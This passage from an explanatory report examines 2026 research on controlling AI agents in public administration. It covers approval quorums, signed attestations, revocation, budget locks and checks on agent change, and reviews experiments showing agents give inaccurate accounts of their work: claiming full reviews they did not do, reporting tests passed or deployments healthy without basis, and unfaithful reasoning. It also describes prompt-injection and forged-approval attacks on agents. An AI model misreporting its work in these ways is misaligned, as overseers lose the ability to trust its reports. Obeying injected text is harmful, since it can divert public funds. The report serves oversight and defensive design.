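To fill in S, the system would query the department's own records. The payment ledger shows that the citizen paid INR 7,000, the land register lists the plot as residential, and the tariff for residential plots is INR 7,000. The register of decisions contains no settlement order.

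Π would identify the refund rule and its version. The rule might allow a refund of up to INR 5,000 if the fee paid exceeded the tariff or an authorised officer had signed a settlement order. Neither condition holds here, so R would mark the refund as inadmissible and B would allow no credential. If r is 2, rejections from the two policy evaluators would be enough to refuse the payment.

The sentence in the attachment does not affect this result. It is evidence only that someone wrote it, and the rule requires an overpayment in the ledger or an officer's order in the register. Even if the agent quoted the sentence in its proposal or added a well-argued paragraph about fairness, the system would still find no order.

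He and Yu (2026) tested a similar attack on *KedgeFlow*, a later design for the step between approval and execution. A tool returned text to the agent containing a forged approval from an administrator, and the system issued no permission. They had written the test policy so that it never treated such text as approval, so the result confirms that their code followed the policy, but not that an institution would write its own policy as carefully.

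The department could easily make a mistake here. Suppose the intake agent saves its summaries in the case database, and the system checks that database to see whether a grievance has been settled. The citizen's sentence would then enter S as an official fact, and every evaluator could approve the refund. To prevent this, the department has to decide which sources count as evidence and keep its agents from writing to them unchecked.

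The system would not detect a wrong entry in the register even if the department did this well. Suppose a clerk had mistakenly listed the plot as agricultural, for which the tariff is INR 2,000. The system would find that the citizen had paid INR 5,000 too much. The refund rule would allow the payment, and B would permit one specific refund to one account for a few minutes. If all the evaluators relied on the same register, they could all approve it. The department would have paid money it did not owe, even though all four invariants held, the evidence record was complete, and an auditor who repeated the decision would get the same answer.

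He and Yu acknowledge this weakness, writing that a proof based on stale or incomplete context "may faithfully encode the wrong basis for authorization" and that evaluators sharing a data source offer less protection than their number suggests. Signatures do not solve the problem either. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026), their later certificate design, lists signed false evidence from a compromised source as a remaining risk. The department would do better to have one evaluator consult a separate source, such as a recent survey of the plot.

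The evidence record would still be useful after such a mistake, because once someone corrected the register, the department could search for every other decision that had relied on the same entry.

A bad rule can do as much damage as a bad fact. If the Australian government had used this framework for Robodebt, Π could have contained a rule that average income proves a debt, and the system would have approved and thoroughly documented the debts. He and Yu demonstrated the same weakness in *KedgeFlow* by giving the system a deliberately lax policy, under which it issued a valid permission and carried out a harmful change.

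### Paying the same refund twice

The boundary B limits the action, resources, period and obligations, but does not separately limit how many times the agent may use the credential. Suppose the payment service pays a justified refund, but its reply to the agent gets lost. The agent may try again within the five minutes and pay the citizen twice. The department could prevent this with an obligation to check the ledger for an earlier refund, provided the ledger updates quickly enough.

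*KedgeFlow* deals with repeated use by attaching a single-use allowance to each permission. The system marks the allowance as used before it contacts the payment service, and does not restore it if the outcome is unknown. Someone then has to find out what happened before any new attempt. In a test of 6,560 simultaneous attempts to use 82 allowances, exactly one attempt succeeded for each allowance. In another test, a simulated target made a change but returned an error, and the system refused the agent's second request.

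These tests ran on one computer with a simulated target. The allowance also cannot stop the department from approving the same refund twice under two different case numbers. If two spouses each filed a grievance about the same fee, the system might create two proofs and two allowances. The department would need to recognise that both cases concerned one payment.

### The test of the framework

He and Yu tested their prototype with 10,000 synthetic requests in a simulated cloud environment. The requests were to delete resources (3,500), change live configurations during a partial failure (4,500) or act in an emergency (2,000). The authors made 2,400 of the requests unsafe in known ways:

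- 900 lacked information about dependent systems.
- 650 relied on out-of-date information.
- 350 targeted protected resources.
- 300 involved "boundary drift", in which an agent tried to use an approved credential for a different action or resource, or after it had expired.
- 200 involved malformed output from an evaluator.

They ran the same requests through two simpler systems. One relied on standing permissions and ordinary audit logs. The other checked each request against written rules, but then used standing permissions to carry it out.

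| Measure | Framework | Standing permissions | Rules-only precheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests blocked or escalated | 100% | 0% | 86% |
| Boundary drift refused | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean number of resources open to change per approval | 1 | 450 | 450 |
| Complete evidence | 100% | 41.8% | 64.6% |
| Decisions successfully reconstructed | 99.9% | 23.0% | 58.7% |

The framework took 58.3 milliseconds on average to reach a decision, and 99% of decisions took no more than 171.3 milliseconds. This delay would hardly matter for a refund. But these times come from fast cloud services, and an old land registry could take much longer to respond. If the system escalates a case, the citizen also has to wait for an official to handle it.

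The 100% figures measure whether the software did what its authors designed it to do in a simulation. The authors chose the kinds of failure, wrote the policies and built checks for those failures. They say the results do not show that the policies were correct or that the system would decide correctly in open-ended conditions. The test did not include a case like the mistaken land classification, in which the information was complete and current but false.

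The headline safety result also counts escalation as success, so a system that refused or escalated every request would score 100%. A fair judgment of the framework also requires knowing how many of the 7,600 valid requests it stopped, which the paper does not report. For a benefits office, wrongly stopping valid payments could be the more serious failure.

The paper also reports ablations, in which parts of the system were removed one at a time. With a single evaluator instead of a quorum, 61 of the 200 cases with malformed output would have gone ahead. Without scoped credentials, all 300 boundary-drift attempts became possible. Without the unified evidence record, auditors could reconstruct only 52.1% of decisions. Each part therefore helped in the simulation, but the ablations do not show how much protection seven evaluators give when they all share the same wrong data.

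### Where the paper's details do not fit

The rules-only precheck let through 336 of the 2,400 unsafe requests, or 14%. He and Yu attribute these misses to out-of-date information and missing information about dependencies. But the precheck refused none of the 300 boundary-drift cases in their table. If those cases count among the 336 misses, only 36 misses came from all the other kinds of unsafe request, so the precheck caught at least 1,514 of the 1,550 cases with old or missing information, or about 98%.

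The paper may have counted boundary drift separately, because it happens after approval. But it does not explain this, and it includes the 300 cases in its total of 2,400. It is also unclear how the paper scored malformed evaluator output for a precheck that has no such evaluators.

The distinction matters to an institution deciding what to buy. If boundary drift accounts for most of the misses, a simple precheck combined with scoped credentials might have stopped about 98.5% of the unsafe requests. The proof and the quorum would have added little to safety in this test, though they would still have made decisions easier to audit. In the ablation, removing scoped credentials left the framework itself open to the same 300 attempts, which makes this explanation more plausible.

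The prototype runs on Amazon Web Services (AWS), and the May 2026 paper says it stores evidence in Amazon's Quantum Ledger Database. But AWS's *Services in Full Shutdown* lists that database as shut down from 31 July 2025, and Willison (2024) had reported the planned closure two years before the paper appeared. The test may predate the shutdown, or the description may be out of date, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy. Nobody can now rebuild the prototype exactly as described, though the design could use a different database because it only requires a record that people cannot secretly change.

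The paper also gives credentials a median life of 300 seconds for destructive actions and 120 seconds for emergencies. According to the paper, the prototype gets them through temporary AWS sessions, which AWS documents as lasting at least 15 minutes. Something else must therefore enforce the shorter limits, and the paper mentions an expiry check by the broker. If that were the only check, someone who stole a credential and bypassed the broker could keep using it until the session ended.

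### Who has tested the design

He and Yu built both OpenKedge and the framework, designed the tests and reported the results. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) describes another test of the OpenKedge prototype on 10,000 simulated requests, 2,500 of them unsafe. This test adds another set of scenarios but is not an independent check, since the framework paper cites *Sovereign Agentic Loops* as another work by He and Yu. No outside team appears to have replicated the framework's results.

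Outsiders can check some parts of the work more easily than others. The code for OpenKedge is public, as are the code, test data and raw logs for *KedgeFlow*. The framework paper gives no link to its code or data, so readers can't settle the question about the 336 misses by looking at the individual cases.

A government department could run a more informative trial with its own closed refund files. The department could include valid claims, forged documents and register entries that officials later corrected, and have people who did not build the system score the results. It would learn how many wrong payments the framework prevents and how many citizens the framework keeps waiting for money they are owed.

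## Formal designs for confirming facts, ranking consequences and withdrawing permission

In the framework that He and Yu tested, the institution's own system looks up the facts before anyone judges an agent's proposal. But an institution rarely holds every fact it needs. A hospital depends on a licensing authority to confirm that a doctor may prescribe a strong painkiller, and a pension office depends on the civil registry to confirm a death.

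### Confirming the facts

Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes that the agent collect such confirmations itself, like a courier. The agent may plan however it likes, but it has no power to carry out the actions that the institution has marked as high-risk. For each of those, it goes through four steps:

1. The agent tells a central service, the hub, which action it wants to take. The hub returns a random identifier for that one request and a list of the attestations it requires.
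2. The agent contacts each source on the list, such as a patient-record system. The source checks one condition and signs its finding with its own private key. The signature also covers the request's identifier and an expiry time.
3. The agent gives the attestations to the hub, which checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times and makes sure that none is missing. A policy engine then applies a written rule to the confirmed facts. The hub refuses the action unless the rule permits it.
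4. If the rule permits the action, the hub either carries it out or gives the agent a scoped credential for it. The hub logs the decision in both cases.

The agent cannot forge an attestation because it does not have the sources' keys. It also cannot use one patient's clearance for another, because the clearance carries the identifier of the original request.

Salfeld-Nebgen's medical example is an agent that wants to prescribe a controlled substance, which Utah's pilot does not allow. The agent needs attestations from the patient's health record, a drug-interaction service and a source that checks registration with the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The hub permits the prescription only if:

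- the interaction service has cleared the drug;
- the DEA licence is valid;
- the patient is at least 18;
- the licence covers the drug's legal category, if the drug is a controlled substance; and
- the hub has already carried out a request to release the patient's earlier records, if the patient has transferred from elsewhere.

The hub signs a receipt for every action it completes. The last condition relies on one of these receipts, so one governed action can depend on another.

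This rule is an illustration and would make a poor clinical standard, because it requires no evidence that the patient needs the drug or that the licence holder has looked at the case. A mistake by one source can also disable the check on another. In the example, the interaction service reports whether the drug is a controlled substance. If it wrongly reports that the drug is not, the hub skips the condition about the licence's legal category.

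Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that a signature shows who made a statement, not whether the statement is true. Each source in this design confirms a different fact, so if the licensing authority has a wrong entry, no second source checks it. In the proof-and-quorum design, by contrast, several evaluators judge the same proposal. An institution could ask for two attestations of the most important facts, if two independent sources exist.

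An agent could also pursue a harmful aim through steps the rules permit. For example, an agent might request a change of address, a replacement identity card and a new bank account for the same pensioner. Each request is ordinary and might meet its own conditions, but together they could divert the pension to a thief. The hub checks the action the agent declares but cannot check its purpose. Salfeld-Nebgen compares this to a doctor who follows every procedure while prescribing for an illegitimate reason.

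Dividing evidence between independent parties is a much older idea than AI agents. Salfeld-Nebgen links it to the separation-of-duty principle that David Clark and David Wilson formalised in 1987 in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Military computer security at the time mostly aimed to keep secrets, but Clark and Wilson were interested in businesses that needed accurate books. They observed that a computer cannot normally verify that a delivery has arrived. A company can address this by having different people authorise the order, record the arrival of the goods, record the invoice and authorise the payment. A false purchase then succeeds only if several people make mistakes or conspire.

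Salfeld-Nebgen replaces these people with separate services and their signatures. Like He and Yu's evaluators, these services may be less independent than they look if they share a data source.

### Ranking the consequences

Few offices could afford to collect several outside attestations every time an agent corrects a typing error. In the Sovereign Assurance Boundary, He and Yu therefore score each proposed action, C, and use the score to decide how much checking it needs:

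R(C) = αB(C) + βP(C) + γD(C) + δI(C) + ηU(C)

The five terms are:

- B, the blast radius, or how many systems and services the action could affect.
- P, the extra access rights the action requires.
- D, the sensitivity of the data involved.
- I, irreversibility, or how hard it would be to roll the change back.
- U, uncertainty about the evidence.

The Greek letters are weights that security engineers set by replaying past incidents and comparing the scores with expert judgements. The weights are supposed to favour more checking when the evidence is uncertain. The score, the institution's policy and any local legal restrictions together place the action at one of six levels.

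| Level | Example | What the level requires |
|---|---|---|
| L0, advisory | Running a diagnostic query | The agent may only read |
| L1, manual draft | Restarting a batch of programs | The agent drafts the action and a person submits it |
| L2, bounded autonomous | Restarting a program that stores no data | A policy engine checks the action against written rules |
| L3, governed autonomous | Adding servers or undoing a software release | Automated validators vote on the action and the recorded evidence |
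| L4, high-stakes autonomous | Changing a firewall or exporting logs | Validators vote, several people sign, and the system checks for revocation |
| L5, prohibited | Deleting audit logs | The agent may never do this on its own |

He and Yu do not publish their weights or the scores that separate the levels, so the numbers in the next table are illustrative. Each term runs from 0 to 10. In this example, a score below 2 leads to L2, a score from 2 to 5 leads to L3, and a higher score leads to L4.

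| Term | Weight | Correct a misspelt street name | Send a file of welfare claimants to a contractor | Stop one person's pension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blast radius | 0.3 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Extra access | 0.1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Data sensitivity | 0.2 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Irreversibility | 0.3 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Score | | 0.9 | 7.9 | 1.4 |

The spelling correction would need only a check against written rules, while the file transfer would need a vote and several human signatures. Both results seem sensible, but the agent could also stop someone's pension with no more checking than it needs to correct a street name. The formula rates stopping the pension as minor because it affects one person and an official could technically restore the payments in seconds. He and Yu designed the formula for cloud systems, and it has no term for hardship.

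An institution could add such a term, but in a weighted sum four low values could still offset one very high one. Setting a minimum level for certain kinds of action would be safer. The design allows this because a low score cannot cancel a policy requirement that covers a whole class of actions. For example, a pension office could place every decision to stop a payment at L4.

He and Yu tested a prototype with 500 proposed actions: 200 on cloud systems, 150 involving software releases and 150 involving data. Three engineers had labelled each action with the right decision and set of checks. He and Yu ran the full set five times, for a total of 2,500 attempts, on a single workstation with simulated targets.

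| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median delay, written rules only | 1.84 milliseconds |
| Median delay with a vote by validators | 185 milliseconds |
| Choice of checks agreed with the engineers | 96.8% |
| Unsafe actions admitted | 0.4% |
| Fewer human approvals than if people approved everything | 68.2% |
| Storage for each certificate | 3.4 kilobytes |

These results are more informative than the earlier framework's 100% safety score because they include failures. If the 0.4% is a share of all attempts, the prototype admitted ten unsafe actions. The five runs repeated the same test, so these may have been the same two actions each time. An agency that made a million changes a year would admit 4,000 unsafe ones at that rate, though a workstation test cannot predict the rate in a real office.

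The 96.8% agreement means that the prototype chose different checks from the engineers for about 16 of the 500 actions. The paper does not report whether those actions got too much checking or too little, which is an important difference. The number of human approvals saved also depends on the mix of work, and an office that mostly makes L4 decisions would save far fewer.

### Withdrawing permission

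An institution may approve an action and then learn, before the agent carries it out, that the approval was a mistake. The Sovereign Assurance Boundary gives each approved action a signed certificate that identifies the exact action, the evidence, the approvals and the policy version. The certificate is valid only for a stated period, so an unused permission lapses even if nobody remembers to withdraw it.

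To withdraw permission faster, He and Yu use a revocation epoch, which works like a shared counter. Each certificate records the counter's value at the time of issue. If someone steals a signing key, the institution might raise the counter from 41 to 42, and every unused certificate marked 41 becomes invalid. Nobody has to keep a list of cancelled certificates. But harmless certificates become invalid too, and the agents holding them have to apply again. The institution can also act more narrowly by suspending one type of action or one region, or by sending all new proposals to people.

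None of this helps if the agent still has its own password to the payment system. In *Sovereign Execution Broker*, He and Yu (2026) add a separate program, the broker, and only it can obtain the credentials needed to change the target system. Before acting, the broker checks that the certificate is genuine, current and unused, and that it matches the request.

The broker then checks the target system again for changes since the approval. Engineers choose which facts matter for each type of action and how much change to tolerate. A land transfer, for example, should stop if the registered owner has changed, but not if only the owner's telephone number has. In a simulated workload where the broker tolerated no change, it refused 4.2% of requests, and even an edit to a description caused a refusal.

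Some target systems have permissions too coarse for this arrangement. A land registry's old software might offer only a general permission to edit parcels, with no way to limit a user to one field. The broker would then have to inspect each request before forwarding it, and refuse any it could not inspect reliably.

He and Yu measured the delay that the broker added on live cloud services. The median was 28.2 milliseconds for a change in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, and 136.9 milliseconds for a firewall change on AWS. More than half of the AWS delay came from checking whether conditions had changed. In nine kinds of simulated attack or fault, with 1,000 cases of each, the broker let no unauthorised action through. As in their earlier tests, He and Yu both chose the attacks and built the defences.

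Revocation was much slower in the cloud test than on the workstation. On the workstation, a new epoch reached the brokers within 12.4 milliseconds in 95% of cases. In the cloud it took up to 5.2 seconds, because each broker checked for the current epoch only every five seconds. A broker would still accept a revoked certificate until it received the new epoch. The prototype handled at most 240 requests a second on AWS, so in the worst case about 1,250 revoked actions could go ahead. More frequent checks would shorten the delay but put more load on the central service.

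In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) describe a stop switch that their company's product checks before every action. Using the switch blocks an agent in the middle of a task at its next step, even if the agent's credential has not expired. They say the switch has to work quickly because operators hesitate to use a slow one. They report no measurements from the product's use.

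Revocation can only stop actions that have not happened yet. Once the revenue department has paid the INR 5,000, it can mark the certificate for investigation and try to recover the money. But demanding repayment is a new action against a citizen, and the department needs evidence for that too. Revoking the certificate also does not cancel a credential that the broker has already issued. The credential keeps working, within its limits, until it expires.

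### Two agents and one budget

Another agent may still act between the broker's last check and the action itself, because on AWS the broker takes about another 47 milliseconds to obtain a credential. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, show how this can make an authorisation stale even when every individual check is correct.

Suppose a team may spend 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. Two agents each want to transfer 1 credit, from different accounts that belong to the team:

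1. The system checks agent A's request. The total would be 10, so it allows the transfer.
2. The system checks agent B's request before A's transfer has gone through. The recorded total is still 9, so it allows this transfer too.
3. A's transfer goes through, and the total rises to 10.
4. B's transfer goes through, and the total rises to 11.

The database detects no conflict because the two transfers change different accounts. They conflict only through the team's budget, which the policy engine read but did not control.

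Peng and Wu's remedy starts by defining a correct result. Even when the agents' actions overlap, the outcome must be one that could have happened if they had acted one at a time, with each action allowed by the totals immediately before it. If A goes first, the total is 10 and B must be refused. If B goes first, A must be refused, so neither order leads to 11.

Peng and Wu's prototype, MasuGate, enforces this definition with locks. Database operators declare which shared totals each rule reads and each action changes. MasuGate locks those totals, applies the rule, makes the change and then releases the lock. Agents that draw on other budgets can keep working in the meantime.

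In one test, 256 requests competed for a budget that could cover only 50. When an ordinary policy engine received the spending total along with each request, the system approved about 81 on average. MasuGate approved exactly 50. A single lock on the whole system also gave the correct result, but it made unrelated work wait. When each action took 10 milliseconds, MasuGate completed 86.4 actions a second, compared with 52.7 for the single lock. When actions took almost no time, the single lock was slightly faster.

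A second test simulated 256 purchases that shared budgets and stock. Peng and Wu compared MasuGate with two existing products, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and Omnigent.

| System | Purchases completed | Valid purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Governance Toolkit | 71.6 | 59.0 |
| Omnigent | 107.6 | 66.2 |
| MasuGate | 70.6 | 70.6 |

The figures are averages over five runs. The Microsoft product kept its own daily cost limit, but its decisions about team budgets and stock were sometimes out of date by the time a purchase went through. The purchases were scripted and involved no language model, which is reasonable for a test of timing but gives little evidence of how often real agents would collide. Peng and Wu also configured the rival products themselves, and the products' makers might have connected them to the database differently.

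Human approval makes the gap much longer. A budget that could cover a purchase when the request arrived on Monday may no longer cover it when an official approves it on Thursday. MasuGate can check the budget again after the approval, which prevents overspending but may waste the official's work. It can instead reserve the money while the official decides. In a test with a one-second approval delay and rival requests for the same money, checking again lost every pending approval, while reserving the money preserved them all.

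If an official takes two weeks to decide on a hardship payment, the money reserved for it is unavailable to other families waiting for help. An office would therefore need a deadline after which a reservation lapses.

MasuGate also works only if every change to the budget goes through it. If a clerk edited the total directly, later checks would be wrong. Payments through an outside bank are even harder to handle, because MasuGate can't include the bank's systems in its lock. Peng and Wu suggest reserving the money first and confirming the payment afterwards, but leave designing that procedure to future work.

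### Rules over whole sequences

An action that is harmless on its own may be harmful because of what came before it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an e-mail outside the company. The agent has permission for both actions, but together they could leak confidential data. Ordinary access control cannot distinguish this sequence from harmless use because it ignores the agent's earlier steps.

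They propose rules that take those steps into account. Each rule is a function:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Each rule is a function with four inputs: the agent (A), the steps it has taken so far (P), the step it wants to take next (s*), and a shared record of what other agents have done (Σ). The result is the estimated probability that the next step would break the rule. For an outgoing e-mail, one rule divides the sensitivity of the most confidential data the agent has read by the highest possible sensitivity, so data rated 6 out of 10 gives 0.6. The shared record is needed when, for example, a bank must keep its advisers and traders apart and one agent passes information to another.

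A policy engine then combines the results of all the rules:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…

If two rules return 0.2 and 0.5, their combined value is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. This is the probability that the agent breaks at least one rule only if the rules are independent, an assumption Kaptein and colleagues do not state. Two rules that respond to the same danger would count it twice, so the system might block more work than necessary.

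Such rules could catch the agent diverting a pension. A pension office might require an official to approve a new bank account if the agent has recently changed the same person's address. But somebody has to anticipate the combination, and an attacker could spread the steps over several months or several agents. Kaptein and colleagues also warn that an agent able to write and run code might bypass the system that records its steps. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

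One of their example rules blocks a high-risk agent from taking an external action unless a human approval appears among its earlier steps. As written, an approval for one e-mail would also allow the next. The rule should require an approval for the specific action, much as Salfeld-Nebgen ties each attestation to one request.

### When the agent changes

A permission can go out of date because the agent has changed, even if the facts of the case have not. The supplier may replace the agent's underlying model, or the agent may save a sentence from a citizen's document in its memory and later treat that sentence as an instruction. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, ask when an old permission should remain valid after such a change.

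In this model, the user fixes two limits at the start. The ceiling, B, is the full set of effects that the agent could ever be allowed to have. The transition envelope lists the kinds of change after which the permission may stay in force. After any other kind of change, the system suspends the permission, even if the agent's next action would be harmless.

Within the ceiling, the agent's active authority can shrink at any time and can grow if the agent meets stated conditions. If the system proposes new authority P′, the agent receives P′ ∩ B, the part of P′ that lies within the ceiling B. A land-registry agent might start with permission to correct spellings and later gain permission to update postal addresses. If the original ceiling excluded changes of ownership, the agent could gain permission to make them only through a new grant from the user, however good its record.

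Zhang and Zhang list six kinds of relevant change:

- the agent's model, instructions or memory;
- its tools or credentials;
- the other agents to which it delegates work;
- the phase of its task;
- the outside material that has come to influence its behaviour; and
- the controls around it, such as approval rules and logs.

The phase of the task is easy to overlook because the agent itself can stay the same from one phase to the next. An agent with permission to test a correction to a tax program might then go on to install it in the live system. It would use the same model and tools, but a mistake would now affect taxpayers.

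Kaptein and colleagues suggest a simpler test, in which the institution registers a cryptographic fingerprint of the agent's definition, including its instructions and tools, and compares it with the agent's current fingerprint at the start of each task. If the two differ, someone must register the agent again. This would catch an unannounced new tool, but not a move from testing to live work. It could also miss a new model that a supplier installs under the same name. A fingerprint of everything, including the agent's memory, would catch more changes but would interrupt the agent each time it saved a harmless note.

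The fixed ceiling is also useful where institutions relax supervision as an agent performs well, as Utah plans to do with prescription renewals. On Zhang and Zhang's approach, good results could justify checking fewer renewals but could never permit the system to prescribe controlled substances. Zhang and Zhang are also wary of evidence that the agent produces about itself, and would want something outside its control, such as an independent audit, before anyone treats its record as a guarantee of security.

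They prove that no change to the agent can give it more power than the ceilings allow. The proof assumes that a separate monitor intercepts every relevant action and correctly identifies what each one can do. A tool labelled "update address" that also redirects payments would break this assumption. The model has not yet been tested, and the researchers say they have not measured how often harmless changes would interrupt an agent's work.

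### What the checks cost

The broker's delays add up in large batches. At its top speed of 240 requests a second on AWS, the broker would take about two hours and 20 minutes to process two million separate pension changes. Attestations from outside organisations could cause much longer delays, especially if an organisation still answers requests by hand. Salfeld-Nebgen considers the overhead justified for high-stakes actions but perhaps not for routine ones.

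Breakdowns are a more serious problem. He and Yu's broker refuses to act when it cannot confirm that a certificate is still valid, and Oswal and Cadeddu accept that technical faults also cause refusals in their system. Refusing is the right response to a suspicious firewall change, but a benefits office that refused every payment during a fault could leave people without money for food. It would need staff who can make urgent payments another way. He and Yu allow for an emergency route that agents cannot use, with its own approvals and logs. Attackers would have good reason to target that route because it bypasses most of the other checks.

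Someone also has to keep the rules up to date. Peng and Wu made five changes to a spending policy, such as adding a limit for each agent, and counted the lines each approach required. With MasuGate, the changes took 18 lines of policy and 4 lines of the sensitive code that controls the database. When the policy was written into that code, the same changes took 22 lines of sensitive code. MasuGate's approach helps reviewers, who can read a policy more easily than a database program. But the exercise was small, and the count leaves out the work of deciding what a new tariff or court ruling requires. In He and Yu's design, changing the policy also invalidates every unused certificate issued under the old version, so an office that updates its rules every week would keep sending agents back for new approvals.

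Finally, someone has to decide which actions need these controls. The hub in Salfeld-Nebgen's design controls only the actions on the institution's list, so an agent can take any other action without an attestation. Oswal and Cadeddu's product refuses any action that nobody has defined and records its name so that an operator can decide whether to add it. This is safer, but an operator with a long queue of blocked work will be tempted to approve new entries quickly.

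In He and Yu's design, security engineers set the weights for consequences. Engineers can judge how many systems an action would affect, but they have no special knowledge of what happens to a family when its benefit stops. The official responsible for the benefit should decide how much checking that action needs, with advice from the engineers and the staff who deal with claimants.

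## Experiments on whether agents describe their own actions truthfully

Neither He and Yu's framework nor Salfeld-Nebgen's hub uses an agent's own account to determine whether it may act. If agents described their work accurately, an institution could rely on those descriptions and avoid much of the effort that such systems require. Several research groups tested agents' accounts in 2026, mostly with agents that write or review software.

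An agent can describe a single action three times: in its reasoning beforehand, in the justification it gives when asking for approval, and in its report afterwards. The revenue department's action agent might plan to check the payment ledger, tell the tahsildar that the ledger shows an overpayment, and later report that it has paid the refund. Any of these statements could be false while the other two are true.

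Most of the 2026 experiments test the agent's report of its actions, because researchers can compare it with a log of what the agent did. Older experiments test the agent's reasoning. Researchers have given less attention to the justifications agents offer when they ask for approval. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work alongside people, scores agents' requests for human authorisation on whether the action needed a person's consent, for example because nobody could undo it. It does not score whether the agent's reasons were true. An official who approves refunds therefore has to judge an agent's justifications largely from evidence about its reports and reasoning.

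### Reasoning that leaves out the real cause

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A). Their written reasoning gave other reasons for the choice and almost never mentioned the pattern.

Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on models that reason at length before answering, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to the questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

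Developers have since replaced these models, and the experiments used test questions rather than actions. The experiments still give a public body a reason not to copy an agent's stated reasoning into a decision letter as the true reasons for the decision. It is much easier to check whether an agent opened a file than why a model chose an answer, which nobody can look up in a log.

### Claims to have read everything

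In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 models to review collections of 100 to 519 files. Three of the five tasks involved software, such as a security audit of a billing service. The other two involved documents: a set of mathematical proofs and a software team's list of outstanding work. Each collection was small enough for the models to take in at once, and the instructions did not pressure the agents to lie.

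Each model attempted each task 20 times, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three software tasks. This left 1,140 runs. The researchers recorded everything each agent received through its tools. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file. By this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. A language model then judged whether each final report disclosed the gap.

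The researchers had also planted between one and four defects in each collection, such as a fraud alarm that no longer triggered any response.

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Covered every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Missed files and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

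In about 80% of the incomplete reviews, the agent misled the reader by claiming to have reviewed every file or by not disclosing that it hadn't. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. More than half of all claims of a complete review would have been false even if agents had made that claim in all 366 runs that did cover every file. The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their readers knew that someone still had to review the remaining files.

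These rates come from demanding tasks, which the researchers developed mainly by testing Claude Opus. They made the collections large because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

Agents can also hand parts of a review to other agents, called subagents. In a further 1,200 runs with six models, Smyth and colleagues required subagents in half the runs and forbade them in the rest. Using subagents reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, and there were fewer misleading reports overall. But the share of incomplete reviews that misled the reader rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, so someone reading an incomplete review was less likely to get a warning. The revenue department's tahsildar would likewise be reading one agent's account of work that several had done.

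Some agents missed a defect even though they had read it. When the researchers gave a model a single flawed proof to approve, the reports that approved it restated the flawed step in its correct form without noting the change. They also claimed that every step had a justification, although the flawed one had none. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one in the file, but they have not established this. An agent reviewing a tenancy agreement could similarly describe the usual terms when the tenant had signed something different.

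### Reports beside the logs of real work

Developers have also recorded their everyday work with coding agents in a public collection called SWE-chat. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, used 5,851 of these sessions to compare agents' plans and final reports with the logs of their actions. They set individual claims beside the log, including these three:

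| Claim in the agent's report | What the log contained |
|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | Searches through the test files, but no test run |
| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | Edits and a status check, but no command to send the changes |
| "Committed merge resolution." | The commands that combined, saved and sent the changes |

Software tests are small programs that check whether other code works, and they produce results only when someone runs them. In the first example, the agent had only searched the text of the tests. They might have passed if the agent had run them, so the log shows that the claim was unsupported but doesn't establish that it was false. A benefits agent would make the same kind of claim if it reported that an applicant was eligible after reading the eligibility rules but not the applicant's income record.

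On average, a report referred to only 9.4% of the agent's actions. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. Any summary leaves things out, but these reports left out too much for an auditor to reconstruct what the agent did. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich asked a language model to identify the kinds of action from the report alone, it scored about 0.2 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

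The researchers also tested whether agents followed their plans. In the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan, agents dropped about 28% of the planned steps on average. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the log. This comparison used only six broad kinds of action, such as reading and writing, so it does not show that particular claims were false. Even so, an official who approved a plan should not take a matching report as confirmation that the agent followed it.

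Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to use a language model to decide whether the log supported each claim. They compared its verdicts with a human reader's on 99 claims. The model accepted 67% of the claims and the human reader accepted 36%, and their verdicts matched on only 56%. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion from the model's overall finding that 35.3% of claims lacked support. An institution that uses one model to check another's reports would first need to compare the checking model's verdicts with a human's.

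In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), one researcher compared 435 reports with the logs, and another verified the results. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%). This study also used SWE-chat, so it does not independently confirm the earlier one. Yang, He and colleagues do not present the figure as a rate for the whole collection.

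Yang and colleagues separately classified 339 claims from cases where a user challenged an agent's report and the agent then admitted a problem. About 69% overstated what the agent had achieved, often after it had done real work. One agent submitted a fix for a live service and reported that the service was "deployed and healthy". A health check had passed, but it had tested the previous version, and the new version had not started. The passport agent made the same mistake when it relied on a check of Oma's old draft.

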